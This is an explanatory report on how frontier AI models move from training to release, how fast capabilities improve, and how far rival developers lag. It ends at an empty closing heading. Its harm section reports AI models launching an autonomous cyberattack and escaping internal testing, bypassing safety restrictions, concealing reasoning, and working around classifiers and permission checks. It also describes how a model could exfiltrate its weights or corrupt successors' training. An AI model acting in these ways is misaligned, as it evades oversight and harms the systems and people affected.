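# How quickly capable AI models can be built and made safe, and how release timing affects risk

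## How does a model get from training to release, and where can harm arise on the way?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. A handful of companies build such models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the West, and several Chinese developers follow behind. Each company largely decides for itself how much safety work to do before releasing a new model. A company that takes longer may reduce the harm its own model does, but competitors then have more time to reach the same capability, and some of them may take less care. Whether waiting lowers the total risk therefore depends on the other developers as well as on the company that waits. Risk here means the probability of harm to people together with the severity of that harm, the usual definition in product safety, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi,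 Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also applies to frontier AI.

Release is only the last part of a longer process, and some of the harm can come before it.

### The stages of development and release

Development begins with pretraining, in which engineers feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a base model, which contains a wide range of information but does not yet work as an assistant.

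Post-training turns the base model into one that people can instruct. Developers train it further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward for good outputs and a penalty for bad ones. Human raters may judge the outputs, or a program may check them, as with mathematics and code. Developers usually alternate between post-training and evaluations until the results satisfy them. They save "snapshots" of the model as they go and test several of these. Outside testers also take part. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists government organisations among the outside testers of that April 2026 model.

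Then the company starts to use the model itself. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. Staff may use the model to write code, generate training data or help build its successor. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) found that this stage typically lasts weeks or months. Some models may never be released. In August 2026 Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily and that the company had no plans to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

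A company can release a model to outsiders in three ways. In a restricted release, only selected users get access. Anthropic chose this for Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, and gave it to a small number of partners for cyber defence. In a general release, paying customers or the public can use the model, but it still runs on the developer's servers. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, and anyone can download and run them. With each step, more people can use the model, and it generally becomes harder for the developer to reverse the release.

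| Stage | Who can use the model | Can the developer undo the step? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The training team | Yes. It can stop the run and delete the weights, and it loses the computing time. |
| Post-training | The training team and hired raters | Yes. It can return to an earlier snapshot. |
| Testing | Evaluation staff and invited outside testers | It can end access, but it cannot reverse what a model did to outside systems during a test. |
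| Internal deployment | Employees, and other AI systems inside the company | In part. It can switch the model off, but the model's code and training data stay in use until someone removes them. |
| Restricted release | Selected outside users, such as security teams | In part. It can close accounts, but users keep what they have obtained. |
| General release | Customers or the public | In part. It can withdraw or change the model, but rivals may already have trained their own models on its outputs. |
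| Release of weights | Anyone | No. |

Only the last row has an unqualified "no". Once other people hold copies of the weights, nobody can recall them, users can run them where no one monitors them, and the built-in protections are easier to remove, as Bengio and colleagues note. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also states that the risks of published weights spread internationally and irreversibly.

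### Three kinds of harm

A person can use a model to do harm, a model can do something that nobody authorised, and people can permanently lose control of AI systems. These risks have different remedies, and the earliest stage at which each can occur also differs.

Misuse by people is the most familiar kind of harm, for example when a criminal uses a model to break into a network or to prepare a chemical or biological weapon. It can start before release, from post-training onwards, as soon as some version of the model follows instructions. During training, developers keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with every request, including harmful ones, for research and for measuring dangerous abilities. Stix and colleagues point out that an employee with access to such a version has capabilities that are unavailable in the public product. Delaney and colleagues treat insiders as one of the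 two main threats from internal models. Only a small group could misuse a model at this stage, but a general release expands the number of possible misusers from the company's staff to all its customers.

A model in pretraining only processes data, so it cannot take unauthorised actions. That risk begins in post-training and testing, when developers give models tools and computers to work with. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where users share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out the attack. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists it among escapes from internal testing, so a later public release would not have prevented it.

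One explanation is that reinforcement learning can strengthen whatever behaviour earns a model a high score, including behaviour that breaks a rule. The Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* (2026) cites it as reporting that models get better at bypassing safety restrictions for higher scores as they become more capable. Some models also reportedly conceal their reasoning or give misleading explanations of it, which makes such behaviour harder to spot.

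The sources are anonymous and outsiders cannot check them, but Anthropic's published monitoring data contain milder cases of the same sort. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks during internal use. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal. Even at this low rate, a company that uses a model heavily will still see such cases.

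Lasting loss of human control is the most serious of the three and the least certain. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a definition from Bengio and colleagues, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An unauthorised action that people stop, like the attack on Hugging Face, does not meet this definition. Bengio and colleagues concluded from evidence published before December 2025 that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for such a scenario but were improving in relevant areas. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty created by recent incidents.

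A company could in principle lose control of a model during training or testing, if the model copied its own weights to a computer outside the company. Internal deployment adds further routes, because a model that helps with AI research may have access to the code, data and oversight systems the company uses to build the next model. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that their account of such access is speculative, since companies disclose little about it. Delaney and colleagues describe how a model with this access might corrupt the training of its successors, and how the damage could build up over several generations before anyone noticed. Anthropic was concerned enough about possible damage to hold a 24-hour alignment review, its first of this kind, before it opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to widespread internal use.

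### Alignment, safeguards and the protection of weights

Developers can make a model safer by changing how it behaves or by adding external safeguards. Alignment is how reliably a model behaves as its developer intends, and developers do most alignment work during post-training. Safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous requests, monitoring, and rules on who gets access. Many developers require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that they set in advance.

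Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, have identical weights, so any difference in safety between them comes from their safeguards and access rules. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those fields, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's classifiers also block some harmless requests.

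The two approaches cover different failures. A classifier can stop a request for help with a weapon even if the model would have complied. It does much less to stop a model from breaking out of a test environment unprompted, which calls for better alignment or a stronger test environment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the company's protections along similar lines. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. For internal deployment it tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely, and for external deployment it adds protection against misuse at scale. OpenAI now also requires the environments in which it trains frontier models to be isolated from the internet, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026).

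Developers do not always distinguish a model's safeguards from its behaviour. Anthropic describes its helpful-only models as versions without safeguards, although how readily a model refuses requests depends partly on its training and is therefore part of its behaviour.

The developer also needs to protect the model's weights from theft. Its classifiers and monitoring run on its own systems, so they don't cover a stolen copy, and the thief can train that copy further until it no longer refuses anything. Poor computer security can therefore make even a well-aligned model with excellent safeguards dangerous. The weights can be stolen at any stage from pretraining onwards, and the developer can't reverse a theft, just as it can't reverse a deliberate release of weights.

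### Four dates, and what a lead is

News reports about AI models often treat four dates as one: the start of training, the end of training, the first internal use and the public release. These can be months apart. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its public launch. Internal use can also begin before training ends. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, apparently before training was complete. The company announced the restricted release six weeks later, on 7 April, so dating the model's abilities from the announcement would place them six weeks too late. Model 2 was used internally but had no planned public release.

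Outsiders often cannot work out the earlier dates. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that the lack of information about internal models makes it hard for policymakers to measure or govern the risks. One published clue is the knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data end. Fable 5.1's cutoff is June 2026, so its training cannot have ended before then, but the cutoff does not show exactly when it ended.

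The dates of different stages are easy to confuse, as coverage of one announcement shows. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay about slowing down AI development. Scripps News covered it under the title *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), WPXI under *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and StanislavKrym, in a forum post, under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Release, training and pretraining are different things, and Anthropic had delayed more than one step. The six weeks refer to the start of pretraining for its next model, which the company moved from November to January without stopping any run partway through.

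If a company postpones only the public release of a model, its staff can still use it, so the dangers of internal use remain. Postponing the start of training delays the new capability itself.

A lead is the time between one developer or country reaching a level of capability and the next one reaching it. If one company has a model of a certain capability in March and a second company reaches that capability in June, the first company leads by three months. The comparison should use the same kind of date for both. Public release dates are the easiest to compare, but they make a company that keeps its best model for internal use look further behind than it is.

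Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He runs one of the competitors and gave no measurements in that passage, so this is only an informed estimate. If a company with a lead of *L* weeks starts its next training run *d* weeks late and its rival does not slow down, the lead shrinks to *L* − *d* weeks, other things being equal. If *d* is larger than *L*, the rival arrives first. A six-week delay would remove nearly half of a three-month lead, but only 12 to 23 percent of a lead of six to twelve months.

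Anthropic planned to use its six weeks to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment work and to set up computing systems that protect model weights better, but nothing obliges its rivals to use the same six weeks that way. Bengio and colleagues warn that the pace of development can push companies to put speed before risk management. Amodei rejects a full stop, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, but he is convinced that developers must "slow down enough to navigate it safely". If a careless rival is a few weeks behind, a long wait may mean that the less safe model comes out first, whereas a developer with a year's lead could do the same safety work and still be ahead.

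## How long does it take to build a more capable model, and what sets the pace?

The faster models are improving, the more a developer gives up by waiting six weeks. In 2026 Anthropic released a new major model every two to three months, although a single model's training run can last much longer. AI systems now do part of the research for the next model, which may be speeding up development.

### The inputs to a stronger model

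Training compute, the total number of calculations that go into training a model, is the product of four quantities:

*training compute = number of chips × calculations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × length of the run*

A developer can use only as many chips as it can buy, house in data centres and supply with electricity. Chips take time to make, and a data centre with its power supply can take years to build, so money spent today mostly helps later models, while the current training run has to use the chips the developer already has.

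A developer can also train a model for longer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. But chips and methods keep improving during a run, and a competitor that starts later can use the better ones. For this reason, Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile.

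A simplified calculation shows where such a limit comes from. Suppose a run must finish on a fixed date and keeps the chips and methods it started with. If chips, methods and budgets together improve at a continuous rate *g* per year, a run of *T* years is worth *T* × e^(−*gT*), which is highest when *T* = 1/*g*. A limit of nine months corresponds to a *g* of about 1.33, or nearly a fourfold improvement each year. If faster research doubled *g*, the best length would fall to four and a half months.

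Better algorithms let a developer get more out of the same chips. A new training method that reaches the same result with half the calculations has the same effect as doubling the compute. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has called such improvements "compute multipliers". Multiplying training compute by these multipliers gives "effective compute", a rough measure of how much capability the training can produce. The same improvements also lower the cost of matching an existing model.

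The length of each task limits how fast reinforcement learning after pretraining can go, because the model must finish an attempt before a grader can score it. A developer can run thousands of attempts at once, but within each attempt the model takes one step after another, so if a task takes five hours, the developer waits five hours for the score. Someone also has to write the tasks and make sure that the grader rewards the right thing.

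New algorithms come from experiments. Researchers train small models with and without a change, then repeat the comparison with larger ones, because some gains disappear at scale. These experiments use chips that could otherwise run the main training job or serve paying customers. More staff can pursue more ideas at once, but they share the same chips and spend more of their time coordinating.

### Run lengths and release intervals

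Training runs of notable models have become about 1.2 times longer each year since 2010, doubling in length roughly every four years, according to Epoch AI. Early in that period, runs took from a few hours to three weeks. Epoch AI expected runs for frontier language models to reach the nine-month limit around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. That projection draws on 38 models whose run length Epoch AI knew or could estimate, each among the five largest by compute when it came out. It is therefore a better guide to the trend than to any particular model of 2026.

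Releases come much faster than this. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, Claude Mythos 5 in June and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. It finished training models at even shorter intervals. Training ended in July for Model 2, in August–September for Model 3 and in September–October for Model 4, the latter two being further unreleased models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

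A developer can release a model every two months even if each one takes longer than that to build. If it starts a six-month training run every two months, it will have three runs under way at any time and finish one every two months. It can also post-train an existing base model further and release the result as a new version, without another pretraining run.

### What six weeks are worth on the Epoch Capabilities Index

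Release dates show how often new models arrive but not how much better they are. For that, Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number per model. A single benchmark is useful only for a few years, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. The index gets around this by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark together with the capability of each model. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

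*score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))*

where *C_m* is the model's capability, *D_b* the benchmark's difficulty, *α_b* how steeply scores rise with capability, and *σ* an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that share tests with each of them. The zero point and the size of a point are conventions, so only differences between scores have a meaning.

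Since 2024 the best public score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year, which is fast by historical standards. Epoch AI found that progress clearly accelerated on several measures around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

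At 14 points a year, six weeks of progress adds about 1.6 points (14 × 6/52), and one point takes about 26 days. A three-month lead equals 3.5 points, and a lead of six to twelve months equals 7 to 14. If the pace doubled, six weeks would add about 3.2 points.

These conversions are averages, but progress comes in steps. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Claude Mythos Preview scored roughly eight points more than Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. At the previous rate on that index, about 15.5 points a year, that gain would have taken half a year. A developer that waits six weeks just before a step of this size gives up far more than 1.6 points, though the same wait just after the step may give up almost nothing.

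### How AI speeds up AI research

Most of the help so far is with programming. A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as engineers did between 2021 and 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic produced all of these figures itself, and nobody has audited them.

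Employees' estimates of their own productivity with AI have also risen quickly. The Decoder reported that in a March 2026 survey of 130 staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview multiplied their output by four, though Anthropic thought the true number was somewhat lower. By October, users of the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

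Such numbers probably don't measure the speed of research. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a real fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic found AI assistance as useful as having all its technical staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered this very unlikely for the models of that time.

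Controlled trials should give a better answer, but they have become harder to run. In these trials, developers submit tasks and must do a randomly chosen subset without AI. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, found that developers had begun to withhold the tasks that AI helps with most. One developer avoided submitting tasks that take two hours with AI and twenty without. Trials that lack these tasks will tend to underestimate how much AI speeds up work.

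Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its review of Anthropic, explains why even a large gain in staff productivity produces a much smaller gain in the pace of capabilities. She starts with effective compute, which grows through additional training compute and better algorithms. To double the total growth rate on their own, algorithms have to improve 2 + *c*/*a* times as fast as before, where *c* and *a* are the earlier growth rates from compute and from algorithms. This factor is 3 if the two had contributed equally and 2.5 if compute had contributed half as much as algorithms, which matches her estimate of 2.5 to 3. She uses a range of 2 to 3 in the rest of her calculation to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share in it.

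Her second step concerns labour, which is only one input to better algorithms. She assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute. If experiment compute stays the same, making progress 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Because the easy improvements are found first, sustaining the faster pace takes more labour over time, and her final estimate is about 10 times the labour.

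That is close to the 12 that staff reported, but the agreement is weak support. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and the required labour would be larger if experiments mattered more than she assumes. The staff reports came from informal polls on the company's chat system, and METR regarded them as very weak evidence, as it had an earlier staff survey (METR, 2026).

A better model can also do more of the research, so its successor arrives sooner and does even more. This is called recursive self-improvement. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that each round leaves less time to check a model before it helps to build the next one. Proposals to limit how developers use new models for research would directly target this process.

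### METR's review of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on whether AI has already changed the pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's data and held about 15 interviews with employees. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. The data covered unreleased models' scores, training compute, headcount, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents.

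METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The blogger thezvi quotes the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In the main measurement, scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

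This result depends heavily on unreleased models. Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 in Claude Haiku 5.5's system card, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models. With public models alone, thezvi writes, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old rate. The difference between public and internal models also helps explain how the public frontier could stay close to 14 or 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index while a company measured much faster progress internally.

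The factor also depends on the method of analysis. METR's results range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choices made, and including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this estimate may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic's own estimates from April 2026 varied about as much, with growth rising by a factor of 1.9 if the change in trend began with Claude Opus 4.5 and by a factor of 4.3 if it began with Opus 4.6.

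METR names further sources of error in both directions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later years look fast by comparison. The estimate could instead prove too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, likewise finds it unclear how well the result applies to complex real-world work.

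METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. 80,000 Hours notes that a round of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted. Employees told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and contributes little on its own so far.

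The public cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

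The published evidence is therefore stronger for an acceleration at Anthropic than for any exact estimate of its size, and the estimate of how much AI contributed relies largely on METR's judgement. The review covered no other company.

### Anthropic's own figures

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September it again reported no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. According to thezvi, that month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 included an estimate that AI had sped up research by a factor of at least 1.5. METR's figure of "about twice as fast" doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's reports, because it measures something different.

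METR's main figure compares the current pace with the pace in an earlier period, whatever caused the change. Anthropic's August statement, as Benzinga (2026) describes it, compares the current pace with what it would be today without AI. METR's estimates allow a rough conversion between the two. If the earlier pace is 1, the current pace is 1.9. If AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.18, so AI alone makes progress about 1.6 times as fast (1.9 divided by 1.18). The same calculation with 2.8, the top of METR's confidence interval, gives slightly more than 2, so the data don't rule out that AI doubles the pace. METR also had data from October, after Anthropic's September statement.

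The different definitions do not prove Anthropic right, however. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August report gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

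The number 2 matters because Anthropic uses it to define a capability threshold. As Cotra summarises the policy, Anthropic reaches the threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Because this definition counts the whole acceleration and not only AI's share, Cotra believes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

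Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, measures the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, according to ratings made by Anthropic's own models. It does not convert directly into speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). The actual effect could be larger, since Claude also assists with the other 74%, or smaller, since its own part takes time and supervision. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates that Claude will lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027, but this extends about half a year of data by nearly another year.

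### What money and AI labour can shorten

AI labour speeds up research most where people were the bottleneck. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five for coding and analysis and five for training runs on a fixed number of chips. AI that makes the coding and analysis ten times as fast cuts the project to five and a half weeks, which is about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even if the coding and analysis took no time, the project would still take five weeks.

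| Step | What more money can do | What more AI labour can do |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining chips and power | Buy more capacity, usually with a delay of months or years | Little for construction, but better software gets more out of existing chips |
| Pretraining | Shorten a run of a given size by using more chips, until coordinating them wastes too much of their time | Make the training code faster and find faults sooner |
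| Reinforcement learning | Run more attempts side by side | Write tasks and graders, though a long attempt still has to run its course |
| Experiments | Run more of them at once | Design, code and analyse them, and drop poor ideas earlier |
| Finding better algorithms | Hire more researchers, with smaller gains from each addition | Do a growing part of the researchers' work, within the limits of experiment compute |

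AI may also shorten some of the remaining waiting time indirectly. If it helps to discover a compute multiplier, every later experiment will need less compute, so AI labour can partly make up for a shortage of chips. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data over the next 12 months, but it was not confident of this because its view changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the underlying analysis, so outsiders cannot tell how soon a shortage of chips for experiments would begin to slow the company.

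## How soon do other developers match a new model, and does releasing it help them?

Chinese AI developers have roughly a sixteenth of the computing power of their US competitors. Yet their best models score about as well as US models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The lag is shorter than their supply of chips would suggest, partly because followers learn from the leaders' models. A developer that delays a release may deny them some of that help. The size of the lag also matters because, in Amodei's view, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China (quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

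### How far behind the followers are

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models, which run only on their developers' servers, by an average of four months and 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since January. Epoch AI has also found that Chinese models have trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The two comparisons overlap because many leading open-weight developers are Chinese, but they cover different periods.

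At the usual pace of 14 to 15 points a year, a gap of 8 points would take more than six months to close. The lag in months is shorter because it is measured from the date a closed model first reached the follower's score, while the gap in points is measured against the best closed model at the time. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored nearly eight points more. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, so the lag of any single model is much less certain than the average.

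The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in cyber skills alone. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had them attack simulated company networks on their own. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6. On the network attacks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so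 the true lag may be slightly shorter. By October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months on Epoch's own cyber index, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model.

Other widely cited figures are judgements made without a calculation, like those in Amodei's November essay, which StanislavKrym excerpted. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy proposals, put the US lead over China at about four to eight months, also without a calculation.

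| Estimate | What it compares | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general capability | 4 months on average | Measurement |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and US models, general capability | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Measurement |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber skills | 4 to 7 months | Measurement |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber skills | 6 to 7 months | Measurement |
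| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | China and the US | 4 to 8 months | Judgement |
| Amodei, November 2026 | US companies with each other | Rarely more than a few months | Judgement |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Chinese models and US companies | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | Judgement |

Even measurements of the lag depend heavily on the choice of test. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a much larger open-weight model, in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculated that it trailed the US frontier by only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, a popular average of benchmarks, but by 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary ECI score. scaling01 trusts the ECI more because the other index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems and doesn't account for how difficult each benchmark is. *How far behind is open-source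 AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) also found a short lag on the Artificial Analysis index, 3.4 months for GLM-5.2. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the US and China at two to three months.

A follower can also match the leading models in one field and be far behind in another. scaling01 found that Kimi K3 matched Claude Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips. But tests by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading US models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

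Most of these figures probably understate the true lag. They count from public release, which leaves out months of internal use at US companies, while Chinese companies tend to release their models quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the US lead for this reason, as a personal estimate. Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may be an artefact, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which can make the models perform worse.

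Nearly all published lags measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. A developer that has just finished a stronger model needs to know how long others will take to match it. For Claude Mythos Preview, scaling01 estimated an ECI score of 161, about 5.5 points above Kimi K3. If the trend of Chinese models continued, they would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its restricted release, with a 90% range of about 9 to 14 months. The trends of the two fastest-improving Chinese companies gave just under nine months. These forecasts assume that past rates continue, but they show that after a large jump, others may take about twice the usual lag to match the leader.

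It is unclear whether the gap is shrinking. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the gap between open and closed models had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. On Epoch AI's general index, however, open-weight models lagged by an average of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, a difference too small to show a trend. Qian argues that people keep describing China as catching up even though evaluations have consistently shown it months behind.

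### Why matching costs less than leading

The first developer to reach a new level of capability has to find out what works, and some of its experiments fail. A follower already knows that level can be reached and often knows roughly how. It can also use algorithms that did not exist when the leader began.

Epoch AI has estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 6 each year, with a wide range of uncertainty. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, put the factor at 16 to 60 for catch-up, meaning the cost of reaching a level that another model has already reached. If the factor is *g* per year, a training run that first cost *C* costs

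*C* / *g*^*t*

after *t* years. A $100 million run would cost about $41 million six months later at a factor of 6, because the square root of 6 is about 2.45. It would cost $25 million at a factor of 16 and about $13 million at 60. With a lag of four months and a factor of 6, the follower would still pay about $55 million.

These costs cover only the final training run. The follower still has to run experiments, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind the GLM models) use much more compute on experiments than on their final runs. Even a follower that knew the leader's method would still lag, because if its training run took three months, the leader would have three more months to improve.

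The yearly factors are also disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* rejects the claim that training efficiency improves exponentially. It argues that many improvements are optimisations for particular hardware or model sizes, which eventually reach a ceiling, and that others come from better data or add new abilities without saving compute. A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, cites published models that reached the same test score with about a tenth of the compute, and no single algorithm obviously explains the difference. It agrees that some of the largest savings, such as those of the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek-R1, came partly from distillation or data labelling.

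This matters for release timing because better algorithms lower a follower's costs whether or not the leader releases anything, while savings from distillation usually require access to the leader's model. The highest catch-up factors may include both kinds of savings.

### What a release gives to rivals

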